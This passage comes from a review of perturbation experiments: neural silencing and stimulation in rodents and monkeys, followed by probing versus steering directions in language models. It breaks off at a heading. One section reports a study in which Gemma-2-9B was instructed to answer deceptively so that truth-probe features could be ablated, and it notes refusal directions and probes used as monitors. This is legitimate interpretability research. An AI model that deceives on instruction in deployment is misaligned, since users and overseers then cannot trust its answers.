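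A ceiling effect is unlikely to explain the whole result. Pinto and colleagues repeated the towers experiment with much weaker laser light, and the map of effects never resembled the one for the visible guide. The result also doesn't look like a general distraction, because silencing different sites produced different errors. Silencing frontal sites, for instance, gave mice a strong preference for one side, and the preferred side varied from mouse to mouse. But the count of 29 out of 29 is probably too high, because each laser spot silenced cortex out to 1.5 or 2 millimetres, a large distance in a mouse, and silencing a site throughout a trial could disrupt other areas that depend on it.

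*Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex* reports a later experiment with shorter silencing, in which inactivating different areas impaired the accumulation of evidence over different timescales. This result is more consistent with the areas making distinct contributions than with silencing causing a single general disturbance.

The effect of silencing a brain area depends on the kind of evidence as well as the difficulty of the task. In *Retrosplenial cortex enables context-dependent goal-directed sensorimotor transformation*, mice licked in response to either a sound or a touch on a whisker. Although the response was the same, silencing auditory cortex reduced licking to the sound, and silencing whisker cortex reduced licking to the touch.

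### Rat parietal cortex and the clicks task

Studies of rat posterior parietal cortex, which is often compared with monkey LIP, have produced a similar conflict. The evidence comes largely from a task in which a rat keeps its nose in a central port while speakers on its left and right play clicks for up to a second. The rat then pokes its nose into the port on the side that played more clicks. Timothy Hanks and others (2015) found neurons in parietal cortex whose firing ramped up during the clicks, and did so faster when the evidence was stronger. They found similar neurons in the frontal orienting fields, which help rats plan turns.

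Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, silenced frontal and parietal cortex with muscimol in 14 rats. They measured side bias as accuracy when the correct port was on the silenced side minus accuracy when it was on the other side. Silencing the frontal area in one hemisphere produced a bias of 52 percentage points. Silencing parietal cortex produced a bias of 4.2 points, which was not reliably different from zero. Parietal doses up to 2,500 nanograms made little difference, although 150 to 300 nanograms had been enough in the frontal area. Silencing parietal cortex on both sides lowered accuracy by a small but statistically reliable 3.6%.

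The rats may have compensated rapidly for the silencing, since the bias in monkeys faded after LIP was silenced. The first group of rats showed a small bias in their first session, but Erlich and colleagues repeated the experiment in two new groups and found no bias, even in the first session. This is good evidence against compensation that builds up over days, though averaging over a whole session could still dilute a bias that fades within a few hundred trials. The clicks task is sensitive to silencing elsewhere in the brain, as *Causal contribution and dynamical encoding in the striatum during evidence accumulation* reports that rats need the front upper part of the striatum to perform it normally.

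Erlich and colleagues then mixed in trials without clicks, in which both side ports lit up and either choice earned a reward. On these trials, silencing parietal cortex in one hemisphere shifted choices towards the silenced side by 26 percentage points, while trials with clicks in the same sessions still showed no such bias.

The brain must use parietal cortex differently on free-choice trials and click trials, because the clicks could not have hidden a side preference as large as the one on free-choice trials. The shift from 50% to 76% is a change of 1.15 in log-odds. The same change on click trials that rats normally get right 80% of the time would make them right 93% of the time on one side and 56% on the other, a gap far too large to miss. Erlich and colleagues interpret the difference as a role for parietal cortex in decisions that the animal makes without external guidance. But the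 free-choice trials also had two lights competing for the rat's attention, and silencing may have made one of them draw less attention.

Silencing parietal cortex did bias the rats' choices on click trials when the frontal area was also silenced on both sides. The bias was 15.1% towards the side of the silenced parietal cortex. Erlich and colleagues suggest that parietal cortex has a weak influence on these choices, which a stronger frontal signal normally overrides.

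### Effects that average accuracy can hide

An area may also affect behaviour in a way the experimenter has not measured. Akrami and others (2018) found in *Posterior parietal cortex represents sensory history and mediates its effects on behaviour* that the rat's parietal cortex carries information about stimuli from earlier trials, and that silencing it reduced the bias those stimuli caused.

Average accuracy is a poor test for such an influence. Suppose a rat would be right 75% of the time on the current evidence alone, and that earlier trials add or subtract 0.4 from the log-odds of the correct answer, equally often. The rat is then right 82% of the time when this bias favors the correct answer and 67% when it favors the wrong one, for an average of 74.3%. Silencing the source of the bias would remove the 15-point difference between the two kinds of trial but raise average accuracy by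 only 0.7 percentage points. Side bias might not change at all, because earlier trials bias the rat to the left about as often as to the right. The nine-parameter model that Erlich and colleagues fitted to the rats' choices would not isolate the effect either, since none of its parameters represents earlier trials.

Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, designed an experiment around effects of this kind. Turning a wheel in one direction earned a reward 80% of the time and turning it in the other 20%, and the better direction switched every 125 to 175 trials after the first block. The mice tended to repeat themselves whether or not it paid. The researchers described this with a model in which the log-odds of turning right are $H_t + R_t + b$, where $R_t$ tracks which side has been paying off, $b$ is a fixed bias, and $H_t$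 is a running average of past choices:

$$H_{t+1} = H_t + \alpha\,(\lambda C_t - H_t)$$

Here $C_t$ is +1 for a right turn and −1 for a left turn, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the habit changes, and $\lambda$ sets how strong it can become. Habit had more than three times the influence of reward.

Neurons whose firing correlated with the habit were almost all in the front part of secondary motor cortex. Silencing this area while the mice chose made them repeat choices less often and respond more slowly. Silencing medial prefrontal cortex at the same point in the trial had no effect, but silencing it after the reward, for several trials in a row, slowed learning. An experimenter who looked only at the choice on the silenced trial would have concluded that the mice did not need medial prefrontal cortex for this task.

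The small effect of silencing rat parietal cortex on accuracy in the clicks task does not rule out an influence on behaviour. But a role in sensory history does not explain why the area's neurons ramp up with the current evidence. These neurons may receive a copy of the total from elsewhere, or contribute to it too weakly for silencing to matter within a one-second trial. Pinto and colleagues suggest that rats might need the area if the evidence lasted longer, as it did in their towers task, where silencing parietal cortex impaired mice. Lengthening the clicks task to several seconds would test this in rats, and the same sessions could show whether silencing weakens the influence of earlier trials.

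## Experiments that record while they perturb

Silencing a brain area can change activity far from the injection, and an experimenter who watches only the animal's behaviour has to guess at those changes. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* reports that when muscimol silenced motor cortex on one side, premotor activity changed in both hemispheres. Some neurons stopped firing during hand movements, while others that had been nearly silent began to fire in bursts. Recording during a perturbation reveals such changes, and it can also show whether a choice signal survives when the neurons around the electrode can no longer affect the choice.

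A small extension of the linear readout shows why this helps. Suppose a site receives an input $i$, and its neurons fire at $i + n$, where $n$ is their own independent noise. If the rest of the brain contributes $z$ to the decision $d$, then

$$d = w(i+n) + z, \qquad \text{cov}(i,d) = w\,\text{var}(i) + \text{cov}(i,z)$$

Only the term $w\,\text{var}(i)$ depends on the site's own neurons firing. The term $\text{cov}(i,z)$ arises because the decision feeds back to the site or because the site shares an input with other areas. An ordinary recording yields only the sum of the two terms. If a drug stops the neurons from firing while the electrode still picks up their input, $\text{cov}(i,z)$ is all that remains.

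### Choice signals without spikes

Hou and colleagues used this approach in MT and V4 by recording local field potentials, the slowly varying voltage around an electrode. This signal combines the activity of many cells and partly reflects the currents that flow when they receive input, so some of it remains when they stop firing. After muscimol, the power of its response to the stimulus fell by 76%. Researchers can divide the signal into frequency bands, measured in cycles per second (Hz), and compute choice probability from the power in each band instead of from spike counts.

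The researchers recorded from MT while two monkeys judged the direction of random dots shown for about 67 milliseconds, and from V4 while two others reported whether a noisy pattern was circular or radial. The recording probe also carried a fine tube for the muscimol, so the researchers could compare the same site before and after an injection on the same day, which they did in 14 pairs of sessions. The drug made the monkeys less accurate, and choice probability can depend on difficulty, so in the analysis the researchers used stronger stimuli after the injection to match the accuracy before it.

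The table gives average choice probabilities from 50 to 250 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared.

| Frequency band | Area | Before muscimol | With spikes silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| High gamma (70–150 Hz) | MT | 0.509 | 0.499 |
| | V4 | 0.532 | 0.503 |
| | Both | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| Low gamma (30–70 Hz) | MT | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| | V4 | 0.535 | 0.524 |
| | Both | 0.526 | 0.521 |

The choice signal in high gamma fell to chance, while the one in low gamma barely changed. No detectable spikes were left at the site, so the remaining low-gamma signal cannot have influenced the choice through the local neurons. Timing would not have revealed this difference between the bands, because before the injection their choice signals emerged about 101 and 110 milliseconds after the stimulus, too close together to distinguish reliably. Studies that identify feedback by its late arrival could therefore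 miss it in cases like this.

At lower frequencies (5–30 Hz), the choice signals varied between monkeys and partly reflected the previous trial. In three of the four monkeys, choice probability just before the stimulus appeared was higher after an unrewarded trial than after a rewarded one. In one of them, it was 0.524 after unrewarded trials and 0.485 after rewarded ones. This difference persisted without spikes.

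Hou and colleagues interpret the high-gamma result as evidence that MT and V4 send signals forward to the decision, but it is weaker evidence than the low-gamma result. High-gamma power closely follows local spiking, so stopping the spikes would remove its choice signal even if those spikes had only received the signal from the decision. The researchers argue that the drug mainly blocked the areas' output, because a decoder could still identify the stimulus from high gamma about as well as before. The decoder's accuracy hardly changed in V4 (62.6% and 61.6%), but in MT it fell from 56.6% to 51.9%, near chance, and eight pairs of sessions are too few to dismiss that drop as noise.

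The low-gamma signal could be feedback, or it could be noise that MT and V4 share with other areas, some of which may contribute to the decision themselves. Silencing may also have changed $\text{cov}(i,z)$, the term it was supposed to isolate. If a monkey relies more on other areas once MT is silenced, and those areas share noise with MT's input, this term grows. The choice probability of 0.521 would then overstate how much of the signal bypassed the local neurons in the intact brain. All these effects are also small, since a choice probability of 0.521 corresponds to a choice correlation of about 0.05.

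### Touch cortex and the superior colliculus

Recording in a second area can show where the effects of silencing go. Nam, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Somatosensory cortex shapes perceptual decision bias via the superior colliculus*, trained mice to lick right if they felt a tap on a right whisker and left if they did not. The mice had to answer either way, so the researchers could tell a missed tap from a failure to respond. On half the trials, the researchers used light to silence the left touch cortex, which receives signals from the right whiskers.

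Silencing made the mice report taps of every strength less often and give fewer false alarms when there was no tap. It lowered the log-odds of a "yes" by about 1.14, enough to turn a 50% chance into 24%. Their sensitivity to the taps did not reliably change.

Silencing the right touch cortex, which receives little direct input from that whisker, made the mice say "yes" more often, even when there was no tap. Silencing both sides did not change the bias and slightly reduced sensitivity. If the deficit had come mainly from lost information, silencing both sides should have been at least as harmful as silencing the left alone. Nam and colleagues also trained some mice with the two licking directions swapped. Silencing the left cortex still reduced "yes" answers, so it had not simply biased the mice against licking to one side.

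The researchers recorded 423 neurons in the left touch cortex and 778 in the left superior colliculus. The colliculus receives signals from touch cortex and whisker signals directly from the brainstem. The researchers trained decoders on normal trials to use the first 100 milliseconds of activity to predict the mouse's answer to a faint tap, then tested them on trials with touch cortex silenced.

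| Area | Choice decoding, normal trials | Choice decoding, touch cortex silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Touch cortex | 71.5% | 50.8% (chance) |
| Superior colliculus | 75.4% | 79.1% |

The decoder's failure in cortex is unsurprising, because the light had removed about 93% of baseline firing there. Still, the failure makes it unlikely that leftover cortical activity guided the remaining correct answers. The colliculus result is more informative, because silencing the cortex weakened the colliculus's response to taps, and the pattern of weakening across tap strengths resembled the behavioural deficit more closely than the loss of signals in cortex did. The same decoder also kept predicting individual choices from colliculus activity.

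A signal in the colliculus could still be a copy of a decision made elsewhere, so Nam and colleagues destroyed part of the left colliculus in six mice. The mice became much worse at detecting taps, and silencing touch cortex then had no further effect. This supports the idea that touch cortex influences detection through the colliculus. However, the lack of a further effect may partly be a floor effect, because the lesioned mice already missed many of the faint taps on which cortical silencing had previously made the most difference.

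The researchers suggest that each side of the colliculus inhibits the other, so silencing one touch cortex upsets the balance between them. In a small set of recordings, activity did rise in the colliculus on the unsilenced side. An imbalance might also help explain why Hong and colleagues' mice recovered so abruptly after losing barrel cortex on one side. The brain could correct the imbalance without relearning how to detect touch. This is speculative, because nobody recorded from the colliculus in those mice.

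### Recovery before the movement

Activity can also recover within a trial. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, recorded from a frontal area of mice that were preparing to lick left or right. During this preparation, they silenced a large part of the area in one hemisphere. When the silencing ended, the activity that normally leads to a lick in a particular direction quickly returned to its usual course. It did not recover when they silenced both hemispheres, so the intact side must have supplied the missing information.

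This is direct evidence for a kind of compensation that Fetsch and colleagues could only infer from behaviour in their study of MT. If the light ends before the animal acts, the area's planning activity may already have recovered, and a recording can show whether it has.

### How many chosen cells are enough

A newer form of optogenetics lets experimenters stimulate individually chosen cells, which an electrode cannot do. They shape an infrared laser beam to strike several of these cells at once, while a microscope records how hundreds of surrounding cells respond. They can therefore select neurons by their tuning and check what the stimulation did.

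In *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, Marshel, Kim and colleagues (2019) trained mice to lick when they saw stripes of one orientation and not when they saw stripes at right angles to it. The researchers then found about 40 cells in each mouse's visual cortex that preferred each orientation. Only one of seven mice responded correctly in the first session in which these cells were stimulated with light and no stripes were shown. The others first had several sessions in which the light accompanied faint stripes of the matching orientation. After that, five mice followed over many weeks were correct on 89% of trials with light alone, compared with 91% with stripes.

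Marshel and colleagues tested whether the mice had simply learned what to do when a particular set of cells was activated. They stimulated new cells with the same preferences, and the mice distinguished these new groups immediately. When the researchers chose cells at random, only three of the seven mice learned to tell the groups apart, and the learning did not transfer to new random groups. Stimulation also activated other cells with matching preferences. From the activity of these other cells, a classifier trained on responses to real stripes could identify which orientation the experimenters had imitated. These results are strong evidence that the effect depended on tuning, although in the trained mice the light had also activated a smaller share of the random cells.

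Performance levelled off once the researchers stimulated about 20 cells with the same preference. The two most sensitive mice could distinguish groups of just two cells in layer 5, a deep layer of the cortex, but each was tested on fewer than 25 trials. No mouse succeeded with single cells.

*Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, by Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019), also reports success with two cells. The researchers used a statistical model to pick neurons with strong links to the group (about 14 cells on average) that responded to the rewarded stripes. Activating two of them could make the mouse lick with nothing on the screen, but only if the rest of the group became active too.

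In the same experiment, stimulating 6 to 13 unrelated cells while the rewarded stripes were visible lowered the mice's score (hit rate minus false-alarm rate) from 81.5% to 66.8%. The recordings showed that activating these cells almost abolished the normal response of the useful group. The cells may therefore have harmed performance by suppressing other neurons, even if their own readout weights were zero. Without the recordings, the lower score might have suggested that the brain treats these cells' activity as evidence against the stripes.

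The smallest number of neurons that has an effect also depends on what the animal has learned to do. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) rewarded mice for detecting the stimulation itself, which targeted cells in barrel cortex chosen without regard to tuning. The mice could detect about 14 active neurons, and performance levelled off at about 37. The threshold fell with practice. Activating more cells also suppressed more of their neighbours, so the mice were detecting a change in the whole local network.

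Like the monkeys that learned to detect a current, mice can learn to use artificial activity that they may not normally rely on. *Optoception* reports that mice learned to treat stimulation in several brain regions as a cue, and that some could detect a single pulse of light. Marshel and colleagues' result is less open to this objection, because their mice responded correctly even when the experimenters stimulated cells for the first time.

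### When effects do not follow tuning

In *Targeted photostimulation uncovers circuit motifs supporting short-term memory* (2021), Kayvon Daie and others stimulated fewer than ten neurons at a time in the frontal area that Li and colleagues studied, while mice remembered which way to lick. They report that the resulting changes in activity lasted for seconds, and that the preferences of the affected neurons predicted which way the stimulation would bias the mouse's later choice.

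Another experiment gave nearly the opposite result. In *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited*, by Gauld, Packer and colleagues, mice compared whisker movements on the two sides of the face and licked left or right. Stimulating cells in barrel cortex biased their choices, and the bias grew with the number of cells stimulated. Most of the effect came from neurons that had shown no task-related activity. A decoder trained on normal activity would have had no task signal to use from those neurons, even though activating them changed the mice's choices.

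Inhibition normally keeps these neurons silent while the mouse feels its whiskers move, so they may be able to influence behaviour strongly but hardly do so in this task. The decoder therefore didn't necessarily miss an important part of the decision.

The same cells can also have different effects at different times. *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state* found that the effect of stimulating chosen neurons varied with the sensory context and the animal's state, such as its level of arousal. A weight measured in an alert animal looking at a blank screen might not apply when the animal is drowsy or judging a stimulus.

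### Natural and unnatural patterns of activity

Neurons in a circuit do not vary independently, so their joint activity during a given task covers only a small part of the patterns that would be possible if they did. In *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (2017), Mehrdad Jazayeri and Arash Afraz argued that how to interpret a perturbation depends on whether it keeps activity within the patterns that occur naturally or pushes it outside them.

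Suppose two neurons always rise and fall together, so that natural activity moves only along the direction $(1,\,1)$. Readout weights of $(1,\,0)$, $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and $(2,\,-1)$ would all produce the same estimate, and so the same behaviour, because each pair adds up to 1. If an experimenter adds one unit of firing to the second neuron alone, the estimate changes by 0, 0.5 or −1 respectively. The experiment reveals a difference in wiring that has no effect on normal behaviour. A change of −1 can suggest that the second neuron opposes a choice, although in natural activity that neuron is never active without its partner.

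Silencing has the same problem, since a completely silent patch of cortex is also an unnatural state, and the off-target effects of losing an input suddenly are one consequence. Marshel and colleagues came closer to a natural perturbation. They could not reproduce the normal pattern exactly, and in trained mice the surrounding cells responded more strongly to the light than to real stripes. But their recordings at least showed that activity moved in the right direction. (Unusual activations in AI models raise a similar difficulty.)

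Unnatural activity can also have surprisingly little effect. A lot of activity in motor cortex produces no movement, which may help explain why. Kaufman, Churchland and Shenoy (2013), in *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution*, point out that motor cortex is highly active while a monkey prepares to reach but keeps its arm still. They looked for evidence that inhibitory neurons block the output until the movement begins, and found none.

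Another possibility is that the arm responds only to certain combinations of activity. Suppose the command to a muscle is $r_1 - r_2$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the firing rates of two neurons. If both neurons fire 20 more spikes a second, the command stays the same, but if only the first fires 5 more, the command changes. The amount of activity a perturbation adds is therefore a poor guide to how much it should change behaviour.

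The same reasoning helps explain how an animal can still move correctly after a large disturbance. A computer model in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* corrects only the combinations of errors in motor cortex that would affect the coming movement, and other combinations can persist without affecting it. Its predictions agree with recordings from mice preparing to lick, in which activity recovered selectively after a brief silencing.

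Daniel O'Shea and others (2022) tested this more directly in *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*. They recorded from monkeys' motor cortex while disturbing it with light and electrical current during reaches. The stimulation altered neural activity considerably, but it changed the reach only to the extent that it moved activity within the small set of patterns the monkey normally used for reaching.

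When a perturbation doesn't change behaviour, the result is therefore hard to interpret without a recording. For example, Yu and Gu's null result in VIP would be stronger evidence against VIP having a role in judging heading if recordings showed that the current had reproduced the activity that a real change in heading produces there. Otherwise, the current may have excited many neurons in a combination that the rest of the brain does not respond to.

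## Reading and steering concepts in language models

Researchers can push a language model's activations along a probe's direction, without the uncertainty in brain experiments about how far a drug has spread or which axons a current has excited. Even so, the direction that best detects a concept is often a poor one for changing what the model does.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, credit Yanai Elazar and others with making this distinction explicit in *Amnesic probing* (2021). Elazar's team removed from a model the information that a probe had found, then measured how the model's behaviour changed. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not reliably predict how much the model's task depended on it. Like a lesion, this removal may be incomplete or may damage unrelated information.

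### From the best probe to the mean difference

Researchers often obtain a steering direction by averaging the activations for examples that have a property, then subtracting the average for examples that lack it. A trained probe usually settles on a different direction, because it also takes into account how activations vary among examples of the same kind. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both directions and a range of others between them. They used three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters (from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families) and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. Their formula for the directions is

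$$w_\lambda = \frac{(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu}{\lVert(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu\rVert}$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations among examples of the same kind, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The number $\lambda$ controls how much the covariance matters. When $\lambda$ is small, the direction is close to the covariance-adjusted discriminant $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, a filter with the same form as the optimal readout of a group of neurons. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction turns towards the plain mean difference, which is a pattern. For the earlier pair of neurons with a noise correlation of 0.8, a $\lambda$ of 0 gives $(1,\,-0.8)$ before rescaling to unit length, a $\lambda$ of 1 gives $(1,\,-0.4)$, and a $\lambda$ of 10 gives roughly $(1,\,-0.07)$.

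To steer, Sadeghi and Becker replaced the activations $h$ with $h + a\lVert h\rVert w_\lambda$. A direction could look better simply because it disturbs the model more, so they compared all directions at the same side effect on unrelated text:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

$N$ is a set of 200 neutral sentences, and $p_0$ and $p_T$ are the model's predictions for the next token (a word or part of a word) without and with steering. The KL divergence measures how far steering moves the predictions, and is zero if they don't move. The researchers chose a small value of $K$ for each model and concept, and compared each direction's effect at the strength $a$ that produced that value.

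The probes were scored with the same calculation as choice probability, comparing examples that had the concept with examples that lacked it. In all six combinations of model and concept, the score peaked at 0.96 to 0.98 when $\lambda$ was near $\tau$, the average variance of a single activation among examples of the same kind. The mean difference scored only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering was strongest for directions much closer to the mean difference, with $\lambda$ between 10 and 316 times $\tau$. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did.

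These results come from one layer in each model. Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten layers per model, and the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Their rule allowed the two sets of best directions to overlap, but the sets were fully separate in 55 of those 59 combinations. The 60 combinations are not independent tests, since layers of the same model share much of their content.

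Sentiment looked like an exception when the probe and the steering prompt used different text. The probe used the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only 24 of those words and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". In that setup, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27% to 56% better. When both used the same text, the direction at $\tau$ steered only 22% to 54% as strongly as the mean difference, and the intermediate direction's advantage vanished in two of the three models. A researcher who trains a probe on one kind of text and steers on another could easily misjudge how well probing and steering agree.

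In the linear readout model, a push of a given length has the most effect along the readout weights. If later layers cancelled noise as a good probe does, pushing along the probe's direction should therefore have steered well. Instead, Sadeghi and Becker could predict where steering would work best by assuming that only the push's component along the mean difference matters. This suggests that the models read these concepts more crudely than a probe can, though the limit on side effects also affected how hard they could push along each direction. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker measured a shift in the relative likelihood of given answers, which might be too small to change what the model would write.

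### The parts of a truth probe

A probe's direction may mix components that affect the model's output with others that do not. To separate them, Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a feature, and $f_i$ is how active it is on a given input. "Sparse" means most features are inactive at any one time. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic, but that alone does not show that the model uses them.

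The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They took an existing truth probe that separated true from false statements almost perfectly (0.98) and ranked 16,384 features in two ways. One ranking used $|w\cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe's weights $w$. The other used how much a small change in $f_i$ would shift the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though that is about 20 times as many as expected by chance.

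Removing 16 features that ranked high in both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features mainly changed the probe's output. The gap was smaller in a stricter test, in which the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and removed them on the other half. In that test, removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

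A further comparison, with 16 features in every group, shows why the small overlap needs care.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by both alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Intervening on the features ranked as most affecting the output flipped no more answers than intervening on those most aligned with the probe. The sensitivity ranking is therefore a poor guide to which features the model uses, so its 12% overlap with the probe's features does not mean that only 12% of those features matter.

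The best group of features was chosen by both alignment and activity, because a feature contributes $f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$ to the probe's output. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds only 0.09, whereas one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 5 adds 1.5. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so this probe does track something that affects the model's answers, even though its largest weights are a misleading guide to which features are responsible.

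Removing 16 shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 in the opposite direction, so the features seem to push the model toward answering "True". Removing them did not make the model honest. Its accuracy, already low because it had been instructed to deceive, fell from 40% to 33%.

### When the information is used

Whether a signal affects the output can also depend on its location in the network. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision model that counts 1 to 10 black squares and rectangles with perfect accuracy. The model divides an image into patches and processes a list of activations for each patch through 12 layers. A summary token gathers information from the patches and produces the answer.

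The researchers trained probes to read the count from individual patches and from the summary token. To test causation, they used activation patching, which copies activations from the model's run on one image into the same layer and position of its run on another. For example, one image might contain a square and a rectangle, and the other only the square. Copying the activations at the rectangle's patches into the second run in an early layer changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, as expected, since this in effect adds an object.

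In the middle layers, the researchers copied only the activations of the square, which was present in both images. The answer still changed from 1 to 2, and copying in the other direction changed it from 2 to 1. The square's patch must have picked up information about the other object, yet a probe could read the total count from such patches only weakly. In the final layers, probes read the count from object patches with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those patches no longer changed the answer. For the summary token, a probe reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the final layers.

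Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still moving information from the object patches to the summary token. Changing the summary token at that stage has little effect because later layers keep writing to it. By the end, the transfer is complete and the network no longer uses the count left in the patches. Similarly, in the experiment by Levi and colleagues, MT's choice signals kept growing after the monkeys had largely stopped using the motion.

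One possible explanation for the middle-layer result is that the probe had to pick the exact count out of ten, whereas a rough signal for "more than one object" might be enough to change a 1 to a 2. The researchers' other examples fit this explanation. Copying the rectangle's patches from an image with three objects into a version with only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The patterns held across 20 pairs of images, but all the results came from one small model on an artificial task.

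### Readable errors that steering did not correct

If a probe can detect that a model is about to make a mistake, pushing the activations the other way might prevent it. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions. The study focused on what it calls overthinking errors, in which the model answers a question correctly in at least six of ten attempts but gets it wrong in another, usually after long reasoning. These made up 31% of all wrong answers.

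A probe distinguished overthinking errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, slightly better than the 66.7% achieved by always guessing the more common kind. Another probe distinguished overthinking errors from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy. Liu then tested 29 fixed steering settings, which varied in direction, layer and strength, on up to 1,273 questions. None reliably improved the model's accuracy. In the main test, accuracy changed by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). Steering along a direction common to all kinds of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

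Steering changed 38% to 56% of answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail, so it was not too weak to matter. The same procedure successfully steered the model's tendency to refuse requests, so the code was not at fault. The probe's confidence in flagging a question was uncorrelated with whether steering helped on that question (correlation −0.002).

Liu attributes this result to a heavy overlap between the overthinking direction and activity the model needs for the task. About 88% of the direction lay along the general difference between right and wrong answers. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect on average. But the drop would also be expected if the direction were itself part of correct reasoning, and Liu acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish the two explanations. A small trained network that adjusted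 the activations differently for each input raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 right ones wrong.

Steering toward correct answers may fail for a simpler reason. Detecting that an answer is probably wrong does not reveal which answer is right, and a fixed direction adds the same push every time even though the correct option differs between questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their activations repeatedly through the same layers. It tested seven ways of choosing a direction for correctness, including the probe's weights, the mean difference and three trained adapters. The outputs changed, but none of the seven consistently increased success on new questions. The tests were small, and the adapter that had raised its reward during training did no better than a random direction on 12 new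 tasks.

Without steering, keeping only the 60% of answers that Liu's correctness probe rated highest still raised accuracy by 5.5 points. Probes like this can serve as monitors even when nobody can use their directions to correct the model.

### Directions that both read and control

Reading and steering agree much better for some concepts, including the language a model writes in. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, collected activations from 20,000 pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages, extracted the main directions of variation, and kept the one that best separated the languages. When activations in layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B were pushed along this direction, the model's responses to English text contained 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% after a random push of the same size. Steering also worked from Chinese to English, between English and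 Spanish, and in a second model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

Removing the axis had less effect. In Qwen, removing it from the early or middle layers left the proportion of Chinese characters in replies to Chinese text at its normal 89%, while removing it from the last layer lowered this to 17.6%. Removal had even less effect for Spanish. The axis is therefore enough to change the language of a reply, but the model probably represents language in other directions too. Srivastav compared the axis only with random directions, so a trained probe might detect language better or steer it worse.

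Srivastav reports that steering preserved the meaning of the text, but at least one published sample contradicts this. Without steering, the model replied in Chinese that Bob Dylan had won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature. With steering, it replied in English that he had not. A small model might make this mistake even without steering, but the sample is a reason to check the output's meaning as well as its language.

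Refusal is the best-known case. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) identified a direction that controls whether a model declines a request. This direction is a mean difference, which is at the end of Sadeghi and Becker's range that tends to steer well. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that a refusal direction in the middle layer of a small Llama model both separated examples almost perfectly (0.988) and steered the model successfully. Billa also cites Anthropic research that found directions for 171 emotion concepts in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and showed that they affected its behaviour.

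How cleanly a persona can be read from a model's activations partly predicts how well it can be steered. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) used 38 sets of multiple-choice questions, 26 about personas and the rest about truthfulness and safety. They computed the mean difference in activations between the two kinds of answer on half of each set, then used it to steer six models on the other half. Steering shifted the models' choices more when the two kinds of answer separated more cleanly in the activations (a correlation of 0.76), though clean separation did not guarantee that steering would work.

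Sadeghi and Becker found another partial match when they asked three models obscure factual questions. They used directions that separated questions a model never answered correctly in six attempts from questions it answered correctly at least once. Steering along the best probe's direction was 73% to 100% as strong as steering along the mean difference. Steering along the mean difference made the models say they did not know in 18% to 44% more of the cases where they had given inconsistent wrong answers, but in only 2% to 5% more of the cases where they had repeated the same wrong answer. It rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one.

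### What separates the matches from the mismatches

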